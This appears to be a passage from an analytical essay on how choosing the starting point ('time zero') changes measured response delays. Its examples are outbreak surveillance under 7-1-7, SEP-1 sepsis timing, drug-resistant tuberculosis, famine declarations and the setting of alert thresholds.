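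The date of first presentation was particularly hard to set. One doctor described patients who come back with the same cough or abdominal pain for eight or ten years, with a diagnosis of chronic lung disease or irritable bowel syndrome that was probably right at the start. At some point a tumor may begin to cause the symptom instead, but no single visit marks the change. A lung cancer patient who was given an invented case history of this kind chose the month in which the cough became different. Another sensible person might choose the first visit about any cough. Coxon and colleagues suggest openly settling for a "date of best fit" in such cases.

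The study was small and tested whether people understood the questions, not how accurate their answers were, so it gives no error rate. It does show that a careful definition can still leave the date uncertain. The Aarhus definitions work well for a patient who finds blood one morning and calls the doctor, but less well for a hazard that begins as a slight change in something already there.

### Signs that look clearer afterwards

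One draft survey question asked patients when they first sought help for symptoms "which you now believe were caused by your cancer". A better wording is hard to think of, but this one encourages patients to search their memories in light of the diagnosis. They might then report a month of tiredness as their first symptom, even if it meant nothing to them at the time.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff studied this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people descriptions of little-known historical events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those who had been told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely, even when it hadn't. The outcome they were told also affected which details they considered relevant. In another experiment, he asked people to answer as if they didn't know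 the outcome, and they still overestimated how much they would have foreseen.

The most serious problem for a first-signal clock is that hindsight changes which details seem relevant. A reviewer who knows that an outbreak happened will look through thousands of old alerts and notice the ones that fit the story, even though those alerts didn't stand out to the person on duty at the time.

The Marburg outbreak in Tanzania shows how the choice of first signal can change the result. On 28 February, one day after falling ill, the fisherman went to a local health facility, where staff tested him only for malaria and then referred him to a hospital. He died on the way. Musyani and colleagues call the visit a missed opportunity. If a reviewer treats that visit as the first signal, detection took 1 day and notification took 15, so the outbreak passes the detection test and fails the notification test,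 and the blame falls on a failure to pass on a warning. If the first signal is the health worker's report on 15 March, detection took 16 days and notification less than one, so the results are reversed and the blame falls on a failure to recognize the warning.

Whether the visit counts as a signal depends on the definition. Malaria is a much more common cause of fever in Tanzania than Marburg virus, so a malaria test was a reasonable first step. But the man had also begun to bleed from his body openings, apparently before he reached the facility, and that should worry a clinician anywhere near Uganda or the DRC. The first signal fairly clearly dates to 15 March under 7-1-7, because nobody recorded a suspicion before then, but probably to 28 February under the Aarhus definition of first presentation.

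Over longer periods, the choice of signal can shift the start by decades. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects cases in which governments were slow to act on environmental and health hazards, including asbestos. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported harm from asbestos dust in 1898. The United Kingdom banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, a delay of 101 years if the clock starts at her report. A skeptic could object that inspectors wrote about many kinds of dust, and that her report stands out because asbestos turned out to be so deadly. A collection of hazards that proved real doesn't show how many similar warnings were false alarms.

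The objection is weaker here than in Tanzania, though. If the skeptic instead starts the clock in 1930, when a British government study documented lung disease among asbestos workers, the delay is still 69 years. Hindsight can distort the date of the first signal without changing the verdict if the delay is much longer than the gap between the disputed dates. Limits of one day and seven days are too short to leave that margin.

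### A rule written beforehand

Defenders of the first signal have a good reply to the problem of hindsight, which is to require a signal to meet a rule written before the event. The reviewer then judges a record by whether it met the rule on the day it was made, not by how ominous it looks now. The 7-1-7 Alliance takes this approach when it accepts a mistaken suspicion only if the case met the definition for reporting.

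*Evaluation of measles outbreak response in Geze Gofa district, South Ethiopia region* uses such a rule. The first patient, a mother with mild symptoms, fell ill on 4 January 2025, and her family didn't think of measles because adults rarely get it. The study dates detection to 15 January, when the number of suspected cases reached five, the national threshold for declaring an outbreak. The rule prevents a reviewer from using hindsight to pick an earlier illness as the first signal, and any two people with the same case list should arrive at 15 January.

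The drawback is that the first four suspected cases don't start the clock. Requiring only one suspected case would start it sooner, but would also start it for many rashes that are not measles. Whoever writes the rule has to decide how many false alarms are worth an earlier start, and South Sudan's totals suggest how many there can be. It is better to decide this before an outbreak, because afterward everybody knows which alarm was real.

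A written rule has two limits that better drafting won't remove. It applies only to what people recorded, so reviewers will rarely find that a clinic with poor notes missed a signal. It also has to be written before the hazard appears. Health authorities can list the signs of measles because they have seen measles. For a hazard nobody has met, they have to rely on a broad sign, such as a cluster of unexplained deaths, and by the time that sign appears the gradual phase may be over.

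## Starting the clock at confirmation

Most alarms turn out to be false, as they did in South Sudan, so dismissing them is a large part of a surveillance officer's job. If a dismissed alarm later proves real, starting the clock at the first signal makes the officer look negligent. Starting it at confirmation avoids this, because the time before someone establishes that the hazard is real doesn't count as delay.

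An outsider can also audit a confirmed date, because the file should contain a laboratory report, a completed checklist or a signed declaration to check against the standard in force on that day. Auditing an emergence date usually means going back to patients to ask when they began to feel ill.

The other reason to wait is the cost of acting. Isolating one patient on suspicion costs little, but slaughtering a region's poultry or closing its markets is expensive, and if officials do either over a rumor, people may not believe them next time. Suppose an action costs C and prevents a loss L if the hazard is real, which has probability p. The action is worth taking when p × L > C, or p > C/L. If the action costs a hundredth of the loss, a 2% chance that the hazard is real is enough. If it costs half the loss, the chance has to be above 50%, and officials may not be that confident without confirmation.

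This reasoning supports waiting only when the action is expensive. It also treats L as fixed, but with a gradual hazard, the loss that can still be prevented usually shrinks while officials wait for confirmation.

### Sepsis and the last criterion

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. It worsens gradually, often over hours, and no single test can confirm it. Hospitals still have to treat it quickly, and the US government measures how quickly they do.

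The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the public insurance program for older Americans, introduced a measure called SEP-1 in October 2015. Under SEP-1, hospitals report whether patients with severe sepsis received sets of tests and treatments, called bundles, within three and six hours of time zero. The three-hour bundle includes blood cultures and antibiotics. A patient's care passes only if staff complete every required item on time.

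SEP-1 defines time zero by criteria, which Rhee, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Variability in determining sepsis time zero and bundle compliance rates*, set out. Three things must be present within a six-hour window:

- a note in the record of a suspected or confirmed infection
- at least two signs of inflammation, such as a temperature above 38.3°C, a heart rate above 90 or more than 20 breaths a minute
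- at least one sign of organ dysfunction, such as systolic blood pressure below 90 or a raised level of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen

Time zero is the moment when the last of these appears:

time zero = max(infection noted, inflammation present, organ dysfunction present)

The clock also starts when a clinician writes "severe sepsis" or "septic shock" in the notes. Taking the maximum here means that the response time begins when the last piece of evidence appears, whereas under 7-1-7 it means that the slowest action determines the response time.

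Suppose a patient has a fever and a fast pulse at 10:00 and a raised lactate at 10:40. The doctor first suspects a blood clot in the lung and doesn't write "possible pneumonia" until 13:00. Time zero is 13:00, so antibiotics are due by 16:00. If a quicker doctor writes the same words at 10:20 for an identical patient, time zero is 10:40 and antibiotics are due by 13:40. If both patients get antibiotics at 15:00, only the slower doctor meets the deadline, although the patients waited equally long.

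### Three readers and eighty charts

SEP-1 should still be a good test of whether confirmation gives a firm date, because its criteria are written in detail, the numbers come from instruments, and hospital records give times to the minute.

Rhee and colleagues drew 80 cases at random from three US teaching hospitals in the second half of 2016. Three people at each hospital read all its sampled charts without seeing one another's answers. One was the official abstractor, the employee who reads records and reports the results to CMS. The other two were doctors or pharmacists with an hour of training in the rules.

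| Difference allowed between the three readers | Cases in which they agreed on time zero |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 29 of 80 (36%) |
| 1 hour | 47 of 80 (59%) |
| 3 hours | 54 of 80 (68%) |

Readers can't reasonably be expected to agree to the minute, so the 36% is less damaging than it looks. The last row is more concerning because in the other 26 cases, at least two readers of the same chart placed time zero more than three hours apart, which is longer than the time allowed for the first bundle. The largest difference between a clinician and an official abstractor was 11.6 days.

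The apparent quality of care also depended on who reviewed the cases. The official abstractors passed 19 of the 80 cases (24%). The stricter clinician at each hospital passed 9 in total (11%), and the more lenient one passed 15 (19%). Disagreement about time zero doesn't explain all of this variation, because the reviewers also had to judge whether staff had completed each item in the bundle. The clinicians' inexperience with the rules may have contributed too.

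The readers disagreed more often when time zero came later in the hospital stay. All three agreed in 25 of the 55 cases where the official abstractor placed time zero in the emergency department or on the day of admission, but in only 4 of the 25 where the abstractor placed it later. Patients who become septic on a ward have been under observation all along, so their charts hold more information, but a reader may have to search dozens of progress notes, some copied and pasted from earlier ones, for the first mention of infection. The reader must then decide whether a failing kidney is a new problem or an old one.

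The sample probably makes the measure look more reliable than it is. It excluded cases that had failed to meet the severe sepsis criteria on chart review, so it mostly tests whether people agree on when sepsis began. Doctors also disagree on whether a patient has sepsis at all. In *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable* (Rhee, Kadri and colleagues, 2016), 94 physicians, mostly intensive care specialists, classified five written case histories. Each history covered the patient's entire course in hospital, so the physicians didn't have to guess what would happen next.

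All but four of the physicians diagnosed septic shock in the one case designed to be unmistakable. On the other four cases, their agreement was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In a case of suspected pneumonia with heart failure, 34% diagnosed septic shock and 30% said that the patient had neither sepsis nor the general inflammation that can precede it. Physicians who felt very confident using the definitions agreed with one another no more than the rest did. Only about a sixth of the physicians contacted took part, but there is no obvious reason why volunteers would disagree more than other physicians.

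Judging by their explanations, respondents mostly disagreed about whether an organ was failing badly enough to count and whether the infection had caused the failure. More information may not have settled these disputes, since they don't seem to have been about missing facts.

Software could remove some of the variation between readers. *Development and validation of an algorithm to identify severe sepsis onset* (Homayouni, Morrell and colleagues, 2026) compared an algorithm with human abstractors on 2,030 cases in Michigan. The algorithm placed the first documentation of infection an average of 20 minutes earlier than the abstractors did. A program can apply the same rule to every chart, which helps anyone comparing hospitals. But the differences in individual cases could be much larger than the average, and there is no gold standard for sepsis that could show whether the program or the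 person was right.

The rules have also changed since 2016. They had reached version 5.18a by May 2026, according to Quality Reporting Center's *SEP-1 Webinar* (2026). Newer versions may be easier to apply consistently, but anyone comparing a hospital's results across several years has to check whether a new version moved time zero.

### What the criteria confirm

Fast breathing, a fast pulse and a raised lactate are common in people who are seriously ill for reasons other than sepsis, so meeting the SEP-1 criteria is weaker evidence than the word "confirmation" implies.

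Rhee, Train and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, reviewed the records of 590 patients who met the criteria in the emergency departments of four teaching hospitals. In 155 of them (26%), the reviewers judged in hindsight that the illness was mainly due to something other than a bacterial infection, such as heart failure or advancing cancer. Some of these patients may also have had sepsis, or a viral infection. But the clock had started for all of them, even though it was supposed to spare doctors from responding to false alarms.

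The same study bears on how well the measured delay reflects the quality of care. Hospitals met SEP-1 for 57% of the patients. Patients whose care failed the measure were less likely than the others to have a fever (24% against 35%) and more likely to be confused or to need a procedure such as a breathing tube. Their doctors had also more often listed a noninfectious illness first among the possible causes. Two patients can have the same time zero even though one has an obvious infection and the other is hard to diagnose, and the second patient's care reasonably takes longer.

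At first sight, compliance seemed to save lives. The odds ratio for death in hospital was 0.60, meaning that the odds were 40% lower among patients whose care met SEP-1. Rhee and colleagues then adjusted for differences between the patients in stages:

- age, other illnesses and similar background facts: 0.71
- the source of the infection as well: 0.71
- the severity of the illness as well: 0.86
- the signs of a complex case as well: 1.08

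The final figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 1.91, so the study can't exclude either a substantial benefit or substantial harm. It also doesn't show that speed is unimportant. Late antibiotics were the first recorded reason for failure in only 42 of the 255 noncompliant cases, and adjustment barely changed the estimate for patients in septic shock. The study does show how a delay caused by a difficult diagnosis can look like poor care.

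Hospitals' Medicare payments now depend partly on these results. SEP-1 joined Medicare's pay-for-performance program for hospitals in fiscal year 2026, in a group of safety measures worth a quarter of a hospital's score, according to the contractor Quality Reporting Center (2024). HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a trade association's summary of the latest rules, lists it in the program through 2032. The program will redistribute about $1.9 billion among 2,448 hospitals in fiscal 2027, though SEP-1 determines only a small part of that.

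Many commenters on the rules called SEP-1 outdated and wanted CMS to stop using it. CMS is considering another measure, which divides the number of sepsis patients who died in hospital or went to hospice by the number that a statistical model predicted. CDC's *Adult Community-Onset (CO) Sepsis Standardized Mortality Ratio (SMR)* describes how hospitals would report it automatically from electronic records. The measure doesn't time the response, so it largely avoids the dispute over time zero, although someone still has to decide who had sepsis and whether it began before admission. Hospitals also can't use a death rate to find where they lost time. Sepsis Alliance, a US charity, supports the new measure but regards SEP-1 as a complement to it.

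Whether a patient has confirmed sepsis can depend on the insurer. Medicare still uses an older set of criteria, known as Sepsis-2, while many private insurers have adopted the stricter Sepsis-3, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Focus on Sepsis Action to Monitor in 2026* (2026).

### Counting from the hospital door

If a time limit for treatment starts at diagnosis, a hospital can meet it by treating patients promptly from then on, however long the diagnosis took. Cardoso, Carneiro and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing mortality in severe sepsis*, warned that this starting point may give doctors "a false reassurance". In SACiUCI, their own study of Portuguese intensive care units, they counted from the patient's arrival at the hospital.

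Their results include an example of the problem, because the time limit for antibiotics in their bundle still ran from diagnosis. Of the 778 patients with severe sepsis, 52% received antibiotics within an hour of diagnosis. Measured from arrival, the median wait was 5 hours, and a quarter of patients waited 13 hours or more. A hospital that looked only at the first figure would think it had treated half its patients almost at once.

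Arrival has clear advantages as time zero because a clerk or a computer records it for every patient, and it doesn't depend on what a doctor suspected or when she wrote it down. In the earlier example, both patients would have the same time zero if they arrived together, and the slower doctor would gain nothing from her late note. The time taken to recognize sepsis would count as part of the delay, as Cardoso and colleagues wanted.

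Counting from arrival can also include time when there was nothing to recognize. If someone arrives with a simple bladder infection and becomes septic ten hours later, all ten hours count as the hospital's delay. In their Portuguese study, Cardoso and colleagues tried to limit this by including only infections from outside the hospital and patients who already had severe sepsis when they entered intensive care. But the median patient entered intensive care 13 hours after arriving, which is long enough for some patients to have deteriorated after they arrived. Only 12% of the patients received the whole core bundle, and Cardoso and colleagues acknowledge that counting from arrival may have made compliance look worse.

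Patients who become septic after admission are harder to handle, because they may have arrived days earlier and for another reason. They made up 25 of the 80 cases in the 2018 study by Rhee and colleagues, and readers agreed least about them. Using arrival as time zero therefore works best for the patients whose time zero was already easier to find.

Starting the clock at arrival also leaves out the days a patient spent ill at home. Arrival is best understood as a convenient substitute for emergence, since it is recorded to the minute but differs from the time of emergence by an unknown amount. Using arrival times also doesn't settle which patients belong in the results, because doctors must still confirm sepsis before anyone knows whose arrival time to look up. If two hospitals diagnose sepsis differently, their delays will cover different kinds of patients even though every arrival time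 is correct.

### A culture that takes weeks

Confirmation can also come in stages, with one date for the hazard's general type and a much later one for the dangerous version. Thailand encountered this when it applied 7-1-7 to extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, which resists several of the most important drugs.

Doctors first diagnose extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis as ordinary tuberculosis, from a sputum smear or a rapid test, and Thai staff enter that day as the detection date. A laboratory then grows the bacteria and tests them against drugs, which takes 3 to 12 weeks. Staff notify the authorities only when the result shows extensive resistance. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* lists ten of these cases among the late notifications. They could hardly have been on time, because Thai law requires a report within 3 hours of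 detection, when nobody yet knows that there is anything unusual to report.

The detection and notification dates refer to different hazards. The Thai team proposes measuring two separate intervals, with detection running from first symptoms to the diagnosis of tuberculosis and notification from the culture result to the report of extensive resistance.

A hypothetical patient falls ill on 1 March and is diagnosed with tuberculosis on 6 March. The culture result arrives on 8 May, and staff report it that day.

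| Rule | Detection (limit 7 days) | Notification (limit 1 day) | Where the 63-day culture wait counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Thai practice | 5 days, met | 63 days, missed | Notification |
| The Thai team's remedy | 5 days, met | 0 days, met | Nowhere |
| Detection dated from the culture result | 68 days, missed | 0 days, met | Detection |

Starting the clock at confirmation is fair to the staff who send the reports, since they can't report a result they don't have. But it leaves nine weeks out of the record, which turns a failure into a perfect score. During those weeks the patient may be taking drugs that don't work and infecting other people. Dating detection from the culture result includes the wait, but nearly every case then fails.

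Some of the wait is unavoidable because the bacteria grow slowly. Late transport of samples and laboratory backlogs could add to it, and a health ministry can reduce both. It would be better to adopt the remedy and also report the time from the tuberculosis diagnosis to the resistance result separately, with a limit based on how long a good laboratory needs.

### Famine

The price of waiting is highest when the criteria for confirmation include the harm itself. Governments, UN agencies and charities judge food crises on a five-level scale called the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which reserves the word "famine" for the worst level. In 2011 an area qualified when it met three conditions:

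- at least 20% of households faced an extreme lack of food
- at least 30% of children were acutely malnourished
- at least two people in every 10,000 were dying each day

In a district of 500,000 people, the last condition means 100 deaths a day, or about 3,000 a month. Some of those people would have died anyway, but most would not. A response cannot be early if its clock starts when famine is confirmed, because confirmation requires that people are already dying in large numbers.

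In Somalia the rains failed in late 2010 and again in the spring of 2011. Analysts issued warnings for months before the UN declared famine in two areas of the south on 20 July 2011. It later added other areas. Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson estimated that the crisis caused about 258,000 deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, roughly half of them before the declaration. A donor that sent food within a week of 20 July would have an excellent response time measured from confirmation, but that figure would not reflect the earlier deaths.

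Defenders of confirmation can point out that aid money rose sharply after the declaration, when months of warnings had failed to raise enough. Confirmation does seem to convince donors that costly action is justified, but donors who know a declaration may be coming also have a reason to wait for it.

A clock that starts at confirmation leaves out everyone who died before 20 July, but an earlier declaration wouldn't have saved all of them. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and kept out many aid agencies, and American counterterrorism laws made others reluctant to work there.

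The IPC can now declare a famine with "reasonable evidence" when the data clearly meet two of the three conditions and analysts judge that the third has probably been met. On 22 August 2025 it announced a famine in Gaza Governorate, the part of the Gaza Strip that includes Gaza City, where records of deaths were incomplete. The rule shortens the wait for proof of deaths but leaves more to analysts' judgment.

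The finding was also harder to verify in a way that everyone accepted. Analysts measured malnutrition by the circumference of children's upper arms, which has a 15% threshold, instead of by weight compared with height, which has a 30% threshold. The Israeli government rejected the finding and accused the IPC of lowering its standard. The IPC replied that both the arm measurement and its threshold were already in its rules. The dispute continued, but it was narrower because both sides could read the same published criteria.

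Even a formal determination can leave a choice between two dates, the date of the conditions it describes and the date it was announced. The Gaza finding described conditions as of 15 August, a week before the announcement. The gap was longer in Sudan, where the IPC announced on 3 November 2025 that famine had been under way in the city of El Fasher in September. By the time of the announcement, the paramilitary force besieging the city had captured it, and many of the people the finding described had fled or been killed.

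## Setting a threshold in advance, or keeping several clocks

Analysts set the famine thresholds in advance, but by the time a crisis meets them, people are already dying in large numbers. For another gradual hazard, a government could record a far lower threshold beforehand and start the clock on the day the figures reach it.

People who favor this approach think some hazards have no start date to discover. Better data won't reveal the day rising antibiotic resistance became a problem, so somebody has to pick one, preferably before anyone knows which date would make the responders look good. Climate scientists do something similar when they date a change from the point where it stands out from natural variation, and so do AI companies when they set capability thresholds for future models. Some supporters would also record several dates for every event, so that no verdict depends on just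 one.

### One malaria outbreak, three alert levels

The 7-1-7 Alliance uses an invented malaria outbreak to explain its rule for endemic diseases. The country's rules call for an investigation when a district has 50 or more suspected cases in a week. In four successive weeks of April 2022, one district has 25, 37, 78 and 152 cases. Staff detect the outbreak on 2 May.

The 78 cases in the week of 17–23 April are the first weekly count to reach 50. Emergence is therefore 23 April, the last day of that week. Detection took 9 days and missed the seven-day limit by two. Now change only the alert level:

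| Alert level (cases a week) | First week to reach it | Emergence | Detection time | 7-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10–16 April | 16 April | 16 days | missed |
| 50 | 17–23 April | 23 April | 9 days | missed |
| 100 | 24–30 April | 30 April | 2 days | met |

In all three rows the same people fall ill on the same days and staff notice on 2 May, so the two-week difference in the result comes entirely from the choice of level.

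Small changes in the level make no difference, though. Any level from 38 to 78 gives 23 April, so the ministry doesn't have to find exactly the right number. This tolerance comes from the speed of the outbreak. Cases roughly double every week, so doubling the level from 50 to 100 delays the start by one week. More generally, if cases grow by a factor g each week, raising the level from L₁ to L₂ delays the start by about

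ln(L₂/L₁) / ln(g) weeks.

If cases grow by only 10% a week, g is 1.1, and raising the threshold from 50 to 100 cases delays the start by a little over seven weeks. The choice of threshold therefore matters most for slow hazards, which are the ones that most need a threshold.

### Alert and response thresholds

Many African countries follow surveillance guidelines that set two thresholds for some diseases. Staff are meant to investigate when a disease crosses the lower one, the alert threshold, and to start control measures when it crosses the higher one, the response threshold. The 7-1-7 Alliance recommends using the first threshold that should trigger an investigation or a response under the country's existing rules, and expects this will usually be the alert threshold.

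When there are several thresholds, the clock should start at the first one that requires staff to act. Suppose the malaria district has an alert threshold of 50, at which staff should start investigating, and a response threshold of 100. A clock that starts at the response threshold gives a response time of 2 days and leaves out the week in which staff should have been investigating.

This also answers the complaint that thresholds are arbitrary fairly well. Nothing about malaria changes at 50 cases, but the country told its staff to investigate at that number, and the 9 days measure how long they took to notice that cases had passed it. The 9 days can't show whether 50 was a sensible threshold, because a country with a threshold of 500 could have excellent detection times and still have large outbreaks.

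The reply works only if somebody has already set a threshold. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* dates the emergence of an endemic disease in Thailand from when cases rise above baseline, but does not state by how much. If the baseline is an average, a large share of ordinary weeks will be above it. The Thai team asks for guidelines for each disease, which would presumably specify the amount.

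### Two deadlines for measles

WHO tracks how often countries start emergency vaccination campaigns on time. The indicator covers six diseases and uses two kinds of time zero:

| Clock starts when | Limit for starting vaccination |
|---|---|
| The first patient falls ill | Ebola 51 days, polio 63 days, measles in non-endemic countries 69 days, yellow fever 86 days |
| Cases cross the epidemic threshold | Cholera 27 days, meningococcal disease 27 days, measles in endemic countries 35 days |

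Countries with endemic measles have 35 days instead of 69, but their clock starts later in the outbreak, by an amount that varies. If the threshold is crossed k days after the first patient falls ill, the endemic deadline comes k + 35 days after those first symptoms. It is stricter than the 69-day limit when k is below 34 and more lenient when k is above 34.

In the outbreak described in *Evaluation of measles outbreak response in Geze Gofa district, South Ethiopia region*, the district reached the national threshold of five suspected cases on 15 January 2025, 11 days after the first symptoms, so k was 11. If WHO's epidemic threshold means that five-case rule, the district had until 19 February to start vaccinating under the endemic limit and until 14 March under the other. In an outbreak where the fifth case came 60 days after the first symptoms, the endemic limit would allow 95 days from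 those symptoms. Converting one limit into the other requires k, which a clock started at the threshold doesn't record.

WHO nevertheless combines both kinds of outbreak in one percentage, but also breaks the results down by disease. A country that eliminates measles would move from one limit to the other, so its score could change even if it vaccinated as quickly as before. The indicator also leaves out any outbreak that had no vaccination campaign. Some of those outbreaks were too small to need one, but others may be the worst failures to respond.

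Under 7-1-7, the same Ethiopian measles outbreak has a detection time of 11 days if the disease counts as non-endemic there and 0 days if it counts as endemic. A district that records the dates of both the first symptoms and the threshold crossing can calculate either interval without deciding which date is the true start.

### Eleven milestones

The One Health timeliness metrics take this idea much further. "One Health" is the view that the health of people, animals, plants and the environment is connected and that the agencies responsible for each should work together. Experts at the Salzburg Global Seminar drew up milestones for human outbreaks in 2018 and extended them to animals in 2019. Fieldhouse, Randhawa and colleagues (2022), in *One Health timeliness metrics to track and evaluate outbreak response reporting*, list eleven:

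1. Predict: somebody issues a valid alert of a possible threat
2. Prevent: an agency steps up surveillance because of that alert
3. Start: the first linked patient or animal falls ill or dies
4. Detect: symptoms, a death or other evidence of the disease appears
5. Notify: the relevant authorities receive an official report
6. Verify: a field investigation or another valid method confirms the outbreak
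7. Diagnostic: a laboratory identifies the cause
8. Respond: an intervention begins
9. Public communication: officials inform the public
10. End: a responsible authority declares the outbreak over
11. After-action review: the agencies involved review the response together

A timeliness metric is the number of days between any two of these milestones, which gives 55 possible intervals. Two of the milestones can come before the outbreak, so for a disease such as cholera, which often follows heavy rain and flooding, a reviewer could start the clock at a flood warning and examine the response to it.

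Measuring several intervals can expose a misleading result. In their study of 81 Ugandan outbreaks, Fieldhouse and colleagues found a median of 0 days from notification to laboratory diagnosis for yellow fever, based on three outbreaks. The median was 0 because the earliest recorded notification in each outbreak was the laboratory reporting its own positive result to the authorities. Yellow fever had the longest median of any disease from start to detection, from detection to diagnosis, and from detection to the end of the outbreak. A reviewer who had only the interval from notification to diagnosis would have concluded that laboratories diagnosed yellow fever very quickly.

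The newest version is CDC's *One Health Timeliness Analysis (OHTA) Toolkit* (2026), which has separate emergence dates for people, domestic animals, wildlife and the environment. Suppose cattle fall ill on 1 March and a vet records the outbreak on 12 March. The first person falls ill on 15 March and a clinic records it on 17 March. The health and agriculture ministries first exchange information the same day. Detection took 2 days in people and 11 in cattle. The toolkit also measures the time from the first detection in any sector to the day the sectors notify each other, which is 5 days in this example. The clinic did well, and the agencies should look at why the vet's record took so long to reach the health ministry.

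For wildlife, the toolkit also separates noticing an event from recording it. If a ranger sees dead fish on patrol and logs them the next day, the toolkit counts the delay as a separate interval. The ordinary 7-1-7 clock would start the notification interval at the log entry and include the delay in the detection time.

### The price of extra clocks

More milestones mean more dates for busy people to find. For Fieldhouse, Nakiire and colleagues (2024), in *How feasible or useful are timeliness metrics*, a researcher looked for all eleven in the reports on 82 Ugandan outbreaks:

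| Milestone | Outbreaks with a specific date |
|---|---|
| Detect | 94% |
| Notify | 70% |
| Start | 65% |
| Respond | 60% |
| Predict | 11% |
| Prevent | 2% |
| After-action review | 1% |

Each missing date removes ten of the 55 intervals. Some dates are missing because an agency took no preventive step and so had no date to record. All ten experts the team interviewed thought the metrics useful, but one warned that they add work for the people writing the reports and that the benefits may take time to appear. A few were also unsure about definitions. For example, officials usually inform the public more than once during an outbreak, so it may be unclear which date to record.

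The milestones can also overlap, and recording two that fall on the same date adds very little. In the 2022 review of 1,014 outbreak reports, 390 gave specific dates for both start and detection, and the median interval between them was 0 days. Detection can't usually have been that fast. A likelier explanation is that both definitions mention the onset of symptoms, so one reported date could supply both milestones.

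Different intervals can show opposite trends. After adjusting for the type of disease and Uganda's experience with it, the 2025 analysis found that the time from detection to response was longer in 2020 and 2022 than in 2018. Over the same years, the time from the start of an outbreak to its end got shorter. A health minister could truthfully report either trend, and with 55 intervals to choose from, could usually find one that looks favorable.

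The obvious remedy is to choose one or two headline intervals in advance and use the rest to find out what went wrong. This restores some of the simplicity that made 7-1-7 attractive to governments, but it again raises the question of which starting point the headline intervals should use. CDC's toolkit doesn't resolve this yet. It has no evidence-based time limits for domestic animals, wildlife or the environment, so users can set their own or judge whether an interval was acceptable.

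### How arbitrary is a threshold?

Analysts who set a threshold by formula still have to choose the formula, and different formulas give different levels. *Malaria's association with climatic variables and an epidemic early warning system* applied three standard methods to the same records from Gezira State in Sudan. The alert level for January was 2,219 cases using the average plus two standard deviations, 1,936 using the third quartile of past years, and 1,500 using a smoothed average known as C-SUM. A January with 1,700 cases would start the clock only under C-SUM.

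Thresholds for measles outbreaks vary similarly. *Estimating the impact of decreasing vaccination response times* starts a simulated outbreak at one case, and acknowledges that this is optimistic because countries typically declare an outbreak at five or more linked cases. Immunization Agenda 2030, a global vaccination strategy, counts a measles outbreak as large or disruptive at 20 cases per million people over 12 months, which is 200 cases in a country of ten million. These thresholds serve different purposes, so they don't have to agree, but anyone who borrows one needs to know what it was for.

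Defenders of preset thresholds can reply that some perform better than others, and that this can be tested. Teklehaimanot, Schwartz and colleagues did so in *Alert Threshold Algorithms and Malaria Epidemic Detection* (2004), using weekly malaria counts from ten Ethiopian districts between 1990 and 2000. For each type of rule, they plotted the number of cases a response might have prevented against the number of alerts over the decade. Simple percentile cutoffs did about as well as more complicated rules. A ministry could use such a plot to decide how many alerts it is willing to investigate.

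*The early warning and response systems in Syria* assessed thresholds by sensitivity (the share of true outbreaks they detect) and specificity (the share of non-outbreaks that don't trigger an alert). For measles, the 85th percentile of past counts had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 63%, while the 75th had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 41%. The study preferred the 85th percentile because it had the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). That index weights the two rates equally, so a ministry more concerned about missing measles outbreaks than about responding to false alarms could reasonably choose the 75th. For acute jaundice, even the preferred threshold detected only 29% of outbreaks.

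### A rise that never crosses the line

Some common formulas can also miss gradual hazards, because rising counts raise the threshold in later years. One of the rules in *Analysing trends and forecasting malaria epidemics in Madagascar* sets the threshold at two standard deviations above the average for the same week in the previous five years. Suppose the counts for that week were 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140. The average is 120 and the sample standard deviation is 15.8, so the threshold is about 152, and a count of 150 this year would not trigger an alert. A count of 160 next year would not trigger one either, because the threshold would have risen to about 162.

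A perfectly steady rise never triggers this rule, however steep it is, because the threshold climbs at the same rate. Real counts are noisier, so some weeks would exceed the threshold by chance. The margin is also thin. Dividing by five instead of four when calculating the standard deviation gives a threshold of 148, which triggers the alert. Even so, a moving baseline is unreliable for dating a slow change. With a baseline fixed at the first five years, the threshold would stay at 152 and the clock would start next year.

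The Madagascar rule requires analysts to leave out epidemic years, which stops a past epidemic from inflating the threshold. They then need a way other than the threshold to identify those years, and a slow rise may not contain a year that stands out.

### Convenient levels and infrequent data

A ministry that controls the threshold can also make its results look better by moving it. In the malaria example, raising the threshold from 50 to 79 would cut the measured detection delay from 9 days to 2. Publishing the threshold in advance and judging each event by the one in force at the time would prevent the crudest manipulation, which is changing the threshold after the event. A report could also give the delay at half and double the official threshold to show how much the result depends on it. The number of cases before detection is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the threshold.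 The district had 292 cases in the four weeks before staff noticed.

Even when the threshold is set in advance, the date it is crossed depends on the counts. The investigators in the example found many of the 292 cases only when they went through clinic records. Counts can also rise without any change in the disease. WHO's *Epidemiological data analysis for the early warning alert and response network (EWARN)* (2019) lists new case definitions, better access to health care and the arrival of several reports in one batch among the causes of false alerts. Staff have to check for these before they treat a crossing as the start of an event.

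The emergence date also depends on how often staff gather the data. The 7-1-7 Alliance uses the last day of the week in which cases cross the threshold. CDC, in an example with monthly counts of brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock, uses the first day of the month. Using the first day of the week for the malaria outbreak would move emergence back to 17 April and lengthen detection time from 9 days to 15.

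Neither convention works well with infrequent data. If staff add up the figures only at the end of a 30-day month, the first-day convention gives a delay of at least 29 days, however alert they are. Under the last-day convention, a district that switches from weekly to monthly counts will often get a later emergence date and a shorter measured delay. Dates for individual cases would largely solve the problem. If the 78 malaria cases were spread evenly over their week, the fiftieth occurred around 21 April, 11 days before detection. But clinics that send only weekly totals can't supply those dates without going back to their registers.

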